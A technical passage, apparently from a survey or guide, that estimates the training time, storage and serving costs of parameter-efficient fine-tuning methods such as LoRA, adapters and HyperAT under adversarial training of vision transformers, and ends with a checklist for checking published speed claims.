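Suppose a team has 25,000 labelled photographs and 12 hours on one A100, and wants a classifier that is robust at ε = 8. It plans to train a Swin-B for 40 epochs on 224-by-224-pixel images. That is one million image presentations, the same number as in Zhao and Bagchi's CIFAR-10 runs, so their training times apply directly. The PGD-2 row is calculated from the other two rows.

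| Attack | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 13.8 hours | 13.6 hours | 12.2 hours |
| PGD-2 | 5.6 hours | 5.1 hours | 4.0 hours |
| FGSM | 3.9 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

PGD-7 exceeds the 12-hour budget whichever parameters the team trains, even with the backbone frozen, so the team has to use fewer attack steps.

The team next decides which parameters to train. A robust Swin-B checkpoint is available, so the team compares linear probing with full fine-tuning, both without attacks. Linear probing on stored features takes a few minutes, and ten epochs of full fine-tuning take 34 minutes. If linear probing reaches 88% clean accuracy and full fine-tuning reaches 90%, a relative difference of about 2%, then the backbone's features suit the photographs, and adapters or BitFit are likely to be at least as robust as full fine-tuning.

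The team chooses FGSM with adapters and divides its time as follows:

- 0.6 hours for the comparison without attacks
- 2.0 hours for three learning rates, with eight epochs each
- 3.4 hours for the main run
- 0.4 hours for a PGD-10 check on 1,000 held-out images after every second epoch

This adds up to 6.4 hours. Checking after every epoch would double the last item to 0.7 hours, about a fifth of the main run. The check uses few images, but each takes ten attack steps instead of one. Checking every other epoch saves time but may mean finding a collapse one epoch later.

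The remaining 5.6 hours are for AutoAttack and any problems. If robustness collapses halfway through, the team can return to the last good checkpoint and train the remaining 20 epochs with PGD-2, which takes about 2.5 hours. Starting again with PGD-2 would take 5.1 hours and leave almost no time for the final test.

A different result in the first comparison would change which parameters to train but hardly affect the compute budget. If linear probing reached only 75% clean accuracy, full fine-tuning with FGSM would be the better choice. The main run would then take half an hour longer, and the learning-rate trials about 20 minutes longer.

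If the team has only an ordinary checkpoint, it should train the whole network and raise ε gradually. Scaled to 40 epochs, the schedule has 10 epochs without attacks and reaches the full ε at epoch 30. With PGD-7 this would take 10.9 hours and leave one hour for everything else. PGD-2 would take 4.7 hours, which is only 1.2 hours more than FGSM, and training is less likely to collapse than with FGSM.

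## Storing and running several robust versions of one model

As attack steps increase, PEFT saves a smaller share of the training time, and attacks also reduce its memory saving. The storage saving does not change, because the size of a saved version depends only on how many parameters training has changed, whether the attack was FGSM or PGD-10. An organization that needs many robust versions of one backbone can store the backbone once and add a small file of trained parameters (a module) for each version.

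### One backbone and fifty modules

At four bytes each, the 85.15 million parameters that Yuan and colleagues updated in full fine-tuning of ViT-B take 340.6 MB, and the 4.85 million of FullLoRA take 19.4 MB. For N tasks, the totals in megabytes are

- full copies: 340.6 N
- one backbone with FullLoRA modules: 340.6 + 19.4 N

Storing models for fifty tasks takes 17.0 GB as full copies, but only 1.3 GB, about a thirteenth as much, as one shared backbone with a module for each task. For a single task, FullLoRA takes slightly more space than full fine-tuning (360 MB against 341 MB) because it needs both the backbone and the module. Saving everything in 16-bit format would halve all these sizes.

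The storage savings can be far larger for language models. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices of GPT-3 at rank 4, which reduced the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted models would take about 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) make the same argument for robust image classifiers in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*. Their method, ADAPT, trains prompts, the patch embedding and the classification layer, which together have about 820,000 parameters, or 3.3 MB, per task. But ADAPT reached at most 19.90% robust accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 34.77% for adversarial full fine-tuning.

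Modules that share a backbone cannot all be trained on one set of attacks computed through the backbone alone. Eskandar and colleagues found that prompts trained on such attacks had 90.3% accuracy against PGD-10 attacks also computed without the prompts, but 3.04% when the attacks were computed through the prompts as well. Each module therefore needs its own attacks during training, and training fifty modules still takes about fifty times the compute of training one.

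### Counting the positions of sparse changes

SAFT, the sparse method of Wang and colleagues, changes fewer weights in ViT-B than FullLoRA trains, but its file is larger than a FullLoRA module because it must store each changed weight's position as well as its value. The values of the 3.1 million changed weights take 12.4 MB. A position among 85 million weights needs 27 bits, which programs usually store as a 32-bit integer, so the positions take another 12.4 MB, for a total of 24.8 MB.

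There are more compact ways to record the positions:

- One bit for every weight in the backbone, marking it as changed or unchanged, takes 10.6 MB and brings the file to 23.0 MB.
- Storing the gap between each changed weight and the next takes about 3.1 MB. The average gap is 27, so one byte is usually enough, and the file shrinks to about 15.5 MB.

The count of 3.1 million may be too low. SAFT selects the top 5% of weights from matrices that hold 84.9 million weights in total. That would be 4.2 million weights, or 34 MB if each position is stored in 32 bits.

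Several versions could share one list of positions, so each further version would add only 12.4 MB. This is plausible for versions trained on the same data, because masks computed with different attacks overlapped by 83% to 92%. However, those attacks all used the same kind of pixel limit, and Wang and colleagues did not compare masks across datasets.

The table gives file sizes for ViT-B, calculated from the parameter counts. If a method's count excludes the classification layer, each version needs another 0.03 MB for ten classes.

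| Method | One version, without the backbone | Fifty versions, with the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 340.6 MB | 17.0 GB |
| SAFT, 32-bit positions | 24.8 MB | 1.58 GB |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 19.4 MB | 1.31 GB |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 18.9 MB | 1.28 GB |
| Adapters, m = 64 | 9.5 MB | 0.82 GB |
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 5.1 MB | 0.59 GB |
| ADAPT | 3.3 MB | 0.50 GB |
| BitFit | 0.4 MB | 0.36 GB |

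When each module is smaller than about 5 MB, the backbone takes up most of the total, so shrinking the modules further saves little, even with fifty versions. Switching from FullLoRA at rank 8 to BitFit would save about 0.2 GB, which is too little to justify accepting a less robust model.

### Training checkpoints

A checkpoint for resuming training contains the optimizer state as well as the weights. With Adam, it takes 12 bytes per trainable parameter, or 1,022 MB for full fine-tuning of ViT-B and 58 MB for FullLoRA. With SGD and momentum, it takes 8 bytes per trainable parameter, or 681 MB and 39 MB respectively.

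These files add up because training with fast attacks requires frequent checkpoints to return to if robustness collapses. A run of 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 has 15,640 training steps. Training with Adam and saving every 100 steps would produce 156 checkpoints, which take up 159 GB with full fine-tuning and 9 GB with FullLoRA. Deleting older checkpoints avoids most of this storage with either method.

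The reduction in storage also depends on leaving the frozen backbone out of each checkpoint. If the program writes the whole model each time, a FullLoRA checkpoint grows from 58 MB to about 399 MB, most of it an identical copy of the frozen weights.

### Gradients exchanged between GPUs

When several GPUs train one model, each usually holds a full copy and processes different images. After the update's backward pass, the GPUs average the gradients of only the trainable parameters. In the common ring method, each of n GPUs sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of these gradients. With four GPUs, each sends 511 MB per update for full fine-tuning and 29 MB for FullLoRA.

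Over a 10-gigabit network, sending these amounts takes about 0.41 and 0.02 seconds. Wang and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for a full fine-tuning step on one GPU, so the exchange could lengthen the step by up to 37%. Over a 25 GB-per-second link inside one machine, it would add less than 2%. Programs can also hide part of the delay by sending the gradients of the upper layers while the backward pass is still computing those of the lower layers.

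GPUs don't need to exchange weight gradients during the attack, because each one perturbs its own images and the weights stay fixed. With PGD-7, full fine-tuning does 17 units of compute for each exchange, compared with 3 in ordinary training, so communication takes a smaller share of the time. If badly written attack code computes weight gradients in every attack step, it may also exchange them each time, which would raise that share again.

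Yuan and colleagues trained on ImageNet with four GPUs, where full fine-tuning took 207 hours and LoRA took 151, or 27% less. LoRA also saved 27% on CIFAR-10, where they used one GPU and so had no data to exchange between GPUs. LoRA's smaller data exchange on ImageNet therefore made no visible difference to the time saved, although the two runs used different image sizes.

### Merging a module into the backbone

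Plain LoRA adds no running time once it is merged into the model. For rank-32 LoRA on five matrices per layer of ViT-B, merging (computing W₀ + BA) takes about 2.5 billion multiply-adds, roughly 15% of the work of classifying one image of 197 tokens. Each merged model takes up a full 341 MB, so it is better to keep the modules separate on disk and merge them only after loading.

Running the module unmerged adds about 5.6% to the arithmetic but can increase the running time by more. Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *Sparse High Rank Adapters* that unmerged LoRA can take up to 30% longer. Added layers slow small batches most, because the GPU has too little work to keep it busy. Hu and colleagues found that adapters, which cannot be merged into the original weights, slowed a GPT-2 model by 2% to 3% when it processed 32 long texts at a time and by 21% to 30% when it processed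 a single short one.

FullLoRA cannot be merged either, because its extra normalization depends on the input. Yuan and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but they timed only training, not the finished models. Training took 8.23 hours with LoRA in the same places and 8.38 hours with FullLoRA, or 1.8% more. LoRA also runs unmerged during training, so this comparison measures only the normalization. After training, LoRA can be merged so that it adds no work, but FullLoRA must still run all its added matrices. This should add at least 5 to 6% more arithmetic and possibly a much larger percentage to the delay for single images.

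Where speed matters, a good alternative to FullLoRA is LoRA in the same places without the normalization. It can be merged into the base weights, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.7 points lower than FullLoRA's (AutoAttack, ε = 8).

### Switching between versions

A program can switch a merged model to another version by subtracting the current module's product, BA, and adding the new module's. Repeated switching may accumulate rounding errors, so keeping an untouched copy of the backbone is safer. Sparse modules are quicker to switch because the program overwrites only the changed weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that loading such a module on a CPU was 5 to 16 times as fast as merging LoRA. Their modules change 1% to 2% of the weights, so SAFT, which changes more, may gain less.

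Merging also prevents a server from handling several versions in one batch. If the modules stay separate, the server can multiply all the images by W₀ together and then add each image's own correction. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of LoRA modules on one language model. Such a server has to keep its modules separate anyway, so FullLoRA's need for separate modules is little disadvantage there.

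*Empower Vision Applications with LoRA LMM* (2024) proposes a mixed mode, in which one module is merged and requests for the others run unmerged alongside it. For each of those other requests, the server must cancel the merged module's correction and add the requested module's own. The mixed mode therefore suits a server where most requests are for one version.

### HyperAT: generating the modules

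HyperAT (Lv and colleagues, journal version March 2026) combines several training losses and generates its LoRA modules with an extra network called a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork takes trainable vectors that identify the training method, the layer and the position within the layer, and produces the matrices A and B for that position. All methods and layers share the hypernetwork's parameters, so another method adds little more than another vector.

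For ViT-B, HyperAT trains 18.26 million parameters, or 73 MB. The number of modules at which it becomes smaller than separate ones depends on how large a separate module is:

| Separate LoRA module | Parameters | HyperAT is smaller from |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, as counted by Lv and colleagues | 9.36 million | 2 modules |
| Rank 32, calculated | 4.72 million | 4 modules |
| Rank 16, calculated | 2.36 million | 8 modules |

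Lv and colleagues' parameter count is hard to reconcile with the rank they give. LoRA at rank 16 on the five matrices they list has 2.36 million parameters, but their figure is close to the 9.44 million for rank 64. Yuan and colleagues report similar counts for FullLoRA, with 2.46 million at rank 16 and 9.62 million at rank 64. HyperAT generates rank-16 modules, so the fair break-even point is eight modules. Separate modules for the four methods that Lv and colleagues combined would take 38 MB, about half as much as the hypernetwork.

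They suggest that one hypernetwork could generate hundreds or thousands of modules, but they tested at most five methods. Adding a version later would also require retraining the shared parameters, which could change all the existing versions, whereas separate modules can be replaced one at a time.

In the main experiments, HyperAT averages the generated modules into one after training, so a user can save that single 9.4 MB module and delete the hypernetwork.

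### Training four methods in the time of one

Lv and colleagues say that training M methods separately for T epochs takes M × T epochs, while HyperAT trains them all in T epochs. The totals are correct, but HyperAT picks one method at random for each batch, so with four methods and 40 epochs, each method gets about ten epochs' worth of batches. The saving comes from training each method for a quarter as long, and the claim holds only if the shared parameters make up for the shorter training.

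The results suggest they largely do. These are robust accuracies for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 (AutoAttack, ε = 8). TRADES and DKL are training losses that compare the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Training method | Separate LoRA | Module generated by HyperAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.25% | 49.15% |
| MART | 47.18% | 49.49% |
| TRADES | 49.07% | 49.85% |
| DKL | 50.40% | 50.21% |
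| All four, averaged into one module | 46.70% | 50.29% |

Three of the four generated modules were more robust than the separately trained ones. Lv and colleagues do not report results for separate LoRA modules trained for ten epochs each, which would take the same total compute and show how much the sharing contributes. They also give no training times in hours.

The DKL row matters most for someone who needs only one robust model. A single LoRA trained with DKL reached 50.40%, slightly more than the combined HyperAT model, and it needs no hypernetwork or averaging.

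### Versions for different threat models

The four HyperAT methods all train against the same limit on pixel changes. A model trained for one limit may be weak against another, such as a limit on the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. In *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore train a specialized model for each of three kinds of limit. Storing full copies would triple the storage, so they use hypernetworks to generate the weights and report saving about 80% of the parameters with a ResNet-50.

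Their method runs all three specialists on each image and uses the output with the lowest entropy, which is the most confident one. It therefore does not reduce the compute needed to run the specialists.

A deployed system needs some way to select a version, since the attack in a given image is unknown. *Elytra* (2025) trains a separate LoRA module against each attack and notes that each module defends only against the attack it targets. *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs* instead trains a pool of modules at several levels of robustness and merges modules from it to suit each new task. Merging avoids running several models, but the merged model needs its own robustness test.

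### When storage matters

Storage matters most with many versions of a large backbone. Fifty full copies of ViT-B fit on an ordinary phone, but fifty copies of InternViT-6B take 1.2 TB. Using LoRA modules at 5.5% of the backbone's size reduces the total to about 89 GB. The difference matters more when the versions stay in GPU memory for immediate use, because GPU memory is much scarcer than disk space.

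Modules also help when many devices need updates. Sending a new ViT-B to 10,000 devices means transferring 3.4 TB, while sending a FullLoRA module means transferring 194 GB in total. Over a connection of 10 megabits per second, each download would take about 16 seconds instead of four and a half minutes. The devices must already have exactly the same backbone, and replacing it later would mean retraining every module.

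Parameter-efficient updates save almost no storage when only one model is deployed. A merged LoRA model takes as much space as a fully fine-tuned one, and FullLoRA takes 19 MB more and runs more slowly.

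## Checking a claimed saving

Three studies compared the training time of PEFT and full fine-tuning under adversarial training, with very different results. Yuan and colleagues found that LoRA took 27% less time than full fine-tuning (8.10 hours against 11.17, with PGD-10). Zhao and Bagchi found that adapters took 2% less with PGD-7. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA took 46% more time per training step (1.629 seconds against 1.118). All three results can be correct, because training time also depends on which gradients the attack code computes and how efficiently the software runs the added layers.

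### Weight gradients that the attack never uses

An attack step needs only a forward pass and the gradient for the pixels, F + Bx. If the program calls a general backward pass, the software also computes a gradient for every trainable weight, and the program discards these before the update. Full fine-tuning then pays for Bw in every attack step, which raises its cost from 2K + 3 units to 3K + 3. PEFT still takes about 2K + 2, because the large matrices are frozen and need no gradients. The ratio is

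(2K + 2) / (3K + 3) = 2/3

for any K. PEFT then appears to save a third of the time, however many attack steps the training uses.

Yuan and colleagues' timings fit this pattern closely. In one run they trained only the patch embedding, which has about 40,000 parameters and adds no layers. It took 7.42 hours, or 0.664 of the time for full fine-tuning, against a predicted ratio of 0.667. If the attack had skipped the weight gradients, the ratio at K = 10 should have been 22/23, or 0.957. LoRA adds 5.6% to the arithmetic of every pass, which raises the predicted ratio to 0.722, and the measured ratio was 0.725.

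The runs with the MART loss provide a separate test of whether the attack steps compute weight gradients. MART also passes the clean images through the network during the update, which adds one forward pass and one complete backward pass. If every attack step already includes a complete backward pass, a training step has 11 equal passes, and one more should add an eleventh of 11.17 hours, or 1.02 hours. If the attack skips the weight gradients, the extra pass adds 3 units to 23 and should take 1.46 hours. Full fine-tuning took 0.96 hours longer with MART than without it.

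This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't link to any code. Anyone who wants to rely on the 27% should look for released code and read the lines that compute the attack's gradient.

If the inference is right, most of the reported saving is available without PEFT. Skipping the unused gradients would cut full fine-tuning from 33 units to 23, or from 11.17 hours to about 7.8. LoRA would take about 7.9 hours, since it has few weight gradients to skip. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning would fall from 207 hours to about 144, compared with the 151 hours that LoRA took.

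Other studies report ratios that are consistent with an attack that does not compute unused gradients. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used PGD-3 to adapt BLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The table compares the measured times, as fractions of the time for full fine-tuning, with the two predictions. The predictions for LoRA include its added arithmetic.

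| Run | K | Measured | Predicted, all gradients | Predicted, pixel gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, patch embedding, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Yuan and colleagues, patch embedding, Imagenette | 10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Yuan and colleagues, LoRA, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| Yuan and colleagues, LoRA, ImageNet | 10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| Zhao and Bagchi, BitFit | 7 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
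| Zhao and Bagchi, linear probing | 7 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Ji and colleagues, LoRA | 3 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Ji and colleagues, linear probing | 3 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

A reader can apply the same test to any paper that reports hours for a method with very few trainable parameters. With a multi-step attack, a ratio of the method's hours to those of full fine-tuning near two thirds suggests that full fine-tuning did unnecessary work. The test is less reliable for methods that add layers, because slow layers can raise the ratio and hide that work.

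### Requesting only the pixel gradient

*Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) recommends leaving out the parameter gradients during an attack. This makes the backward pass twice as fast and the whole attack 1.5 times as fast, without changing the attacked images. These figures match the unit count, which falls from three to two per attack step. For a complete PGD-7 training step with full fine-tuning, the count falls from 24 units to 17, a saving of 29%. Freezing the backbone as well saves only 6% of the remaining units.

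In PyTorch, the change takes one line:

```
# computes gradients for the pixels and all trainable weights
loss.backward()
grad = x_adv.grad

# computes the gradient for the pixels only
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x_adv)
```

According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *What's the difference between torch.autograd.grad and backward()?*, `backward()` fills the `.grad` field of every tensor that the user supplied and marked as needing a gradient. These tensors include the weights, whose `.grad` fields the optimizer later reads. `torch.autograd.grad` returns the gradient directly. According to another thread, *Does torch.autograd.grad save gradient?*, it computes only the gradients it needs and leaves the `.grad` fields unchanged.

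The first version is easy to overlook because it does not change the results. The program has to clear the .grad fields before the update anyway, and the model then trains exactly as it would with the second version. The only signs are a longer run and sometimes higher peak memory. For ViT-B, a complete set of leftover gradients takes up 0.32 GiB if the program clears it only after the attack. Leftover gradients also make the memory saving from PEFT look larger than it is.

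Requesting only the pixel gradient saves time but not activation memory, because the software stores the inputs of all trainable matrices during the forward pass, before the program specifies which gradients to compute. Freezing every parameter before the attack and unfreezing the trainable ones before the update saves both. The memory saving matters mainly when the attack determines peak memory use, or when the program processes the update in smaller batches than the attack.

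Two quick checks show whether existing code computes gradients it doesn't use. The weights' .grad fields should be empty after an attack and before the update. An attack step on the plain backbone should take the same time whether the backbone's weights are trainable or frozen.

### The running time of LoRA's small operations

Unused gradients make PEFT look faster than it is, so they cannot explain why Wang and colleagues found LoRA slower. A more likely cause is that LoRA's extra operations take up a far larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

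Ko measured this in ordinary training of three language models on an A100. The table gives milliseconds per batch of four 512-token texts.

| Model | Forward, full fine-tuning | Forward, LoRA | Backward, full fine-tuning | Backward, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 97.7 | 114.9 | 124.3 |
| GPT2-medium (345 million) | 27.5 | 48.7 | 36.1 | 44.7 |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 37.1 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 81.6 |

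LoRA made the forward pass 58% to 77% longer. Its backward pass was also longer, although it skips the gradients of the large matrices. According to Ko, this happens because a GPU runs a model's operations one after another, and LoRA's thin matrices give it too little work to keep all its processors busy. Longer inputs reduced the slowdown for TinyLlama. LoRA's total time per batch was 36% longer than full fine-tuning's at 512 tokens and 11% longer at 1,024.

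In Ko's LLaMA2-7B runs, one epoch took 7 hours 17 minutes with LoRA. This was 20% longer than with trainable columns, which used the same number of parameters but added no layers.

Attack steps increase this overhead. For GPT2-xl at 512 tokens, an ordinary training step takes 177 milliseconds with full fine-tuning and 222 with LoRA, or 26% longer. Suppose the same timings applied to training with seven attack steps, and computing weight gradients took half of the backward pass's time in full fine-tuning. Each attack step would then take about 119 milliseconds with full fine-tuning, because it can skip those gradients, but up to 222 with LoRA. The complete training step would take up to 76% longer with LoRA. The gap widens because full fine-tuning also skips the weight gradients in attack steps, whereas in ordinary training only LoRA skips them, which partly offsets the time its extra operations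 take.

By a rough estimate, moving data could account for most of LoRA's extra time in the ViT-B runs of Wang and colleagues. For 128 images of 65 tokens each, one activation with 768 numbers per token takes 25.6 MB. For each adapted matrix, a simple LoRA program reads the input, writes the correction, rescales it, and adds it to the frozen layer's output. With five adapted matrices in each of 12 layers, LoRA adds about 34 GB of data movement per forward and backward pass. An RTX 4090 can move about 1,000 GB per second, so this takes about 34 milliseconds per attack step. If the attack was PGD-10, the total would be about 0.38 seconds per training step, compared with a measured difference of 0.51 seconds. Wang and colleagues do not state the number of attack steps for these timings, so the estimate shows only that this explanation is plausible.

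The overhead also depends on the program. Yuan and colleagues' run with a LoRA of the same size took only 9% longer than their patch-embedding run, close to the 8% expected from its added arithmetic. Combining the rescaling and addition with the matrix product would avoid much of the data movement. Their older GPU, an RTX 3090, also lowers LoRA's relative overhead. It has less than half the arithmetic speed of an RTX 4090 but nearly the same memory speed, so moving data takes a smaller share of the total time.

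### Merging LoRA during the attack

A program can avoid most of this overhead by adding BA to W₀ before the first attack step. For the batch above, this merge takes less than 1% of the arithmetic of one forward pass. Then only the update has to run the separate LoRA layers.

The timings from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much time merging saves. If the attack is PGD-10 and computes no unused gradients, the 1.118 seconds for full fine-tuning cover 23 units, 20 of them in the attack, so ten merged attack steps would take 0.97 seconds. One LoRA update takes about an eleventh of the 1.629 seconds measured for LoRA, or 0.15 seconds, which brings the total to 1.12 seconds. Assuming PGD-7 instead gives almost the same total. Merging should therefore remove nearly all of LoRA's 46% time penalty, but LoRA would still be no faster than full fine-tuning.

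Merging has some disadvantages:

- A separate merged copy of ViT-B takes 0.32 GiB, more than half of the 0.58 GiB that LoRA saves on weights, gradients and optimizer state. Changing the weights in place avoids the copy but risks rounding errors.
- It works for plain LoRA but not for FullLoRA.
- Some LoRA programs use dropout, which randomly sets part of the module's input to zero during training. Ghiasvand and colleagues do this for a quarter of the values. A merged attack has to run without dropout, which changes the training examples slightly, although it matches how the finished model will run.

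### The costs reported for AdvLoRA and AdvCLIP-LoRA

AdvLoRA initializes LoRA's two matrices by clustering the pretrained weights instead of using random numbers and zeros. Ji and colleagues, who developed it, compared its time and memory use with that of five other methods on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. Time and memory are given as fractions of those for full fine-tuning.

| Method | Trainable parameters (millions) | Time | Memory |
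|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 223 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, rank 10 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| AdvLoRA, rank 10 | 2.8 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| UniAdapter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Aurora | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Linear probing | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

AdvLoRA trains 80 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but takes only 6% less time. Ji and colleagues explain that it takes longer than LoRA because of the clustering and a further alignment step before training. These steps take the same time however many epochs follow, so they would matter less in a run longer than five epochs.

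Aurora has the fewest trainable parameters but takes more time and memory than full fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues also found it slower, at 11.48 hours against 11.17, and attribute this to the many extra matrix products in Aurora's factorization. Their full fine-tuning probably computed unused gradients, and Aurora would take almost 50% longer than the corrected full fine-tuning estimate of 7.8 hours.

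The cost table may not measure adversarial training, because the paper marks adversarially trained models with an asterisk elsewhere and the table has none. But the relative times fit PGD-3. In ordinary training, linear probing should take about a third of the time of full fine-tuning, not 79%, unless both methods shared some other large cost. BLIP's training does add a shared cost, a second copy of the network that processes each batch, but a forward pass through it is much too short to explain the difference.

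The memory saving is also plausible. With Adam and 32-bit numbers, LoRA removes about 2.5 GiB of gradients and running averages from a model with 223 million parameters. If that accounts for the whole 15% saving, full fine-tuning peaked at about 16 GiB, which would fit on the 32 GB GPUs that Ji and colleagues used. The paper gives no absolute memory figures to confirm this.

Ghiasvand and colleagues have published no training times for their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, and base their claim of efficiency on its small number of trainable parameters. Its compute can be estimated from the number of attack steps. Going from four to six steps per update raises the estimate from 10 units to 14. With 16 images per class, the extra steps raised average accuracy against PGD-20 at ε = 2 from 62.4% to 67.0%, so the highest robustness comes from the slower settings.

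A small training set does not guarantee a short run. At 16 images per class, training on most of the datasets takes 8,000 updates with 32 images each, or 256,000 image presentations. Food101 has only 1,616 training images in this setting, so the model sees each about 158 times. With ten attack steps, the run takes about 5.6 million units, where one unit is a forward pass of one image. FGSM with PEFT takes less, about 4 million units, for 20 epochs on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

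Adversarial training with CLIP can also save computation by reusing text features, which ordinary classifiers don't have. The attack changes only the images, so the program can compute the text features for the class names once per update and use them in every attack step. LoRA changes the text encoder at each update, so the program must then recompute them. On ImageNet, with 1,000 class names and 16 images per batch, running the text encoder in every attack step could add a lot of computation.

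### LoFT's threefold saving

*LoFT* (2024) reports a much larger saving from a LoRA-based method for self-supervised learning, which pretrains a network on unlabelled data before fine-tuning it. Pretraining and fine-tuning together took 9.44 hours, a third as long as the best earlier method.

LoFT trains only 1% to 5% of the parameters during fine-tuning, and it also moves adversarial training from pretraining to fine-tuning. The threefold saving is relative to methods that attack the model throughout pretraining, so it reflects both changes and does not measure what LoRA saves over adversarial full fine-tuning.

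An example shows how much the second change can save. Let ordinary pretraining take p hours and ordinary full fine-tuning f hours, and assume PGD-7. Adding attacks multiplies the time of either stage by 17/3. LoRA lowers the factor for fine-tuning to about 16/3. The total times are

- attacks in pretraining only: (17/3)p + f
- attacks in fine-tuning only, all parameters trained: p + (17/3)f
- attacks in fine-tuning only, with LoRA: p + (16/3)f

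If pretraining takes 5.6 times as long as fine-tuning, the totals are about 32.7f, 11.3f and 10.9f. Moving the attacks cuts the total by a factor of 2.9, and adding LoRA raises that factor to 3.0. These are assumed values, not LoFT's own settings, but LoRA's share of the saving would be small for any multi-step attack whose code skips unused gradients.

The saving also depends on how many tasks share the pretrained network. Robust pretraining happens once, while attacks during fine-tuning are repeated for every task. In the same example, robust pretraining takes less total compute from the seventh task onward, provided that ordinary fine-tuning preserves enough of the robustness. A user who downloads a finished checkpoint does no pretraining, so the threefold saving disappears for that user.

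### A checklist

The following checks apply to published claims and to a team's own comparisons.

1. **The baseline.** Compare methods that start from the same checkpoint and count the same stages. Check what the method actually trains, too. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, use a LoRA branch for clean images but train the whole feature extractor on attacked ones, so the name does not imply a frozen backbone.

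2. **The attack code.** Use the same code for every method, request only the pixel gradient, and merge LoRA during the attack where possible. Report K, since a saving measured with FGSM will shrink with PGD-10.

3. **Precision, batch size and GPU.** Keep all three the same. Lower precision speeds up large matrix products more than LoRA's small operations, so it can make LoRA look worse. If PEFT frees enough memory for a larger batch, report that as a second comparison, because the larger batch may also change robust accuracy.

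4. **Time to equal robust accuracy.** Multiply the time per step by the number of steps each method needs to reach the same accuracy against the same attack. With PGD-7, PEFT takes 16 units per step instead of 17. It loses this advantage if it needs more than 42.5 epochs to match 40 epochs of full fine-tuning. Some published totals are projections. Wang and colleagues, for example, calculated their 40-epoch hours from the time per step.

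5. **Peak memory.** Record the peak over the attack and the update together, for at least two complete training steps. Adam creates its running averages at the first update, so a measurement that stops earlier will miss them. Ordinary training is no substitute, particularly for linear probing and side networks.

6. **The hyperparameter search.** Include every trial run. Xu and colleagues found robust fine-tuning highly sensitive to hyperparameters, and PEFT methods often need learning rates of their own, as LoRA did in the runs of Yuan and colleagues. With PGD-7, PEFT saves the equivalent of 2.5 epochs in a 40-epoch run, so one extra trial of three epochs uses up the saving. Using one learning rate for all methods avoids the search but can make a method fail. On the captioned photographs of MSCOCO, Ji and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00001, and adversarial training with LoRA slightly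 lowered average recall under PGD-3 at ε = 1, from 58.4% to 57.7%. On the video dataset MSR-VTT, with a rate ten times as high, it raised recall from 25.3% to 38.8%. The datasets differ, so the learning rate is only a possible cause.

7. **The robustness test.** Count it separately, because PEFT hardly reduces it. For each image that resists every attack, standard AutoAttack takes 100 steps of its first attack, 100 steps against each of nine other classes in the next two, and up to 5,000 forward passes in Square Attack. This comes to about 8,800 units. If 45% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images resist, they alone take about 40 million units. Training for 40 epochs takes 34 million with PGD-7 and full fine-tuning, and 8 million with FGSM and PEFT. Testing 1,000 images instead reduces the cost to about 4 million units, but makes small differences between methods harder to detect.
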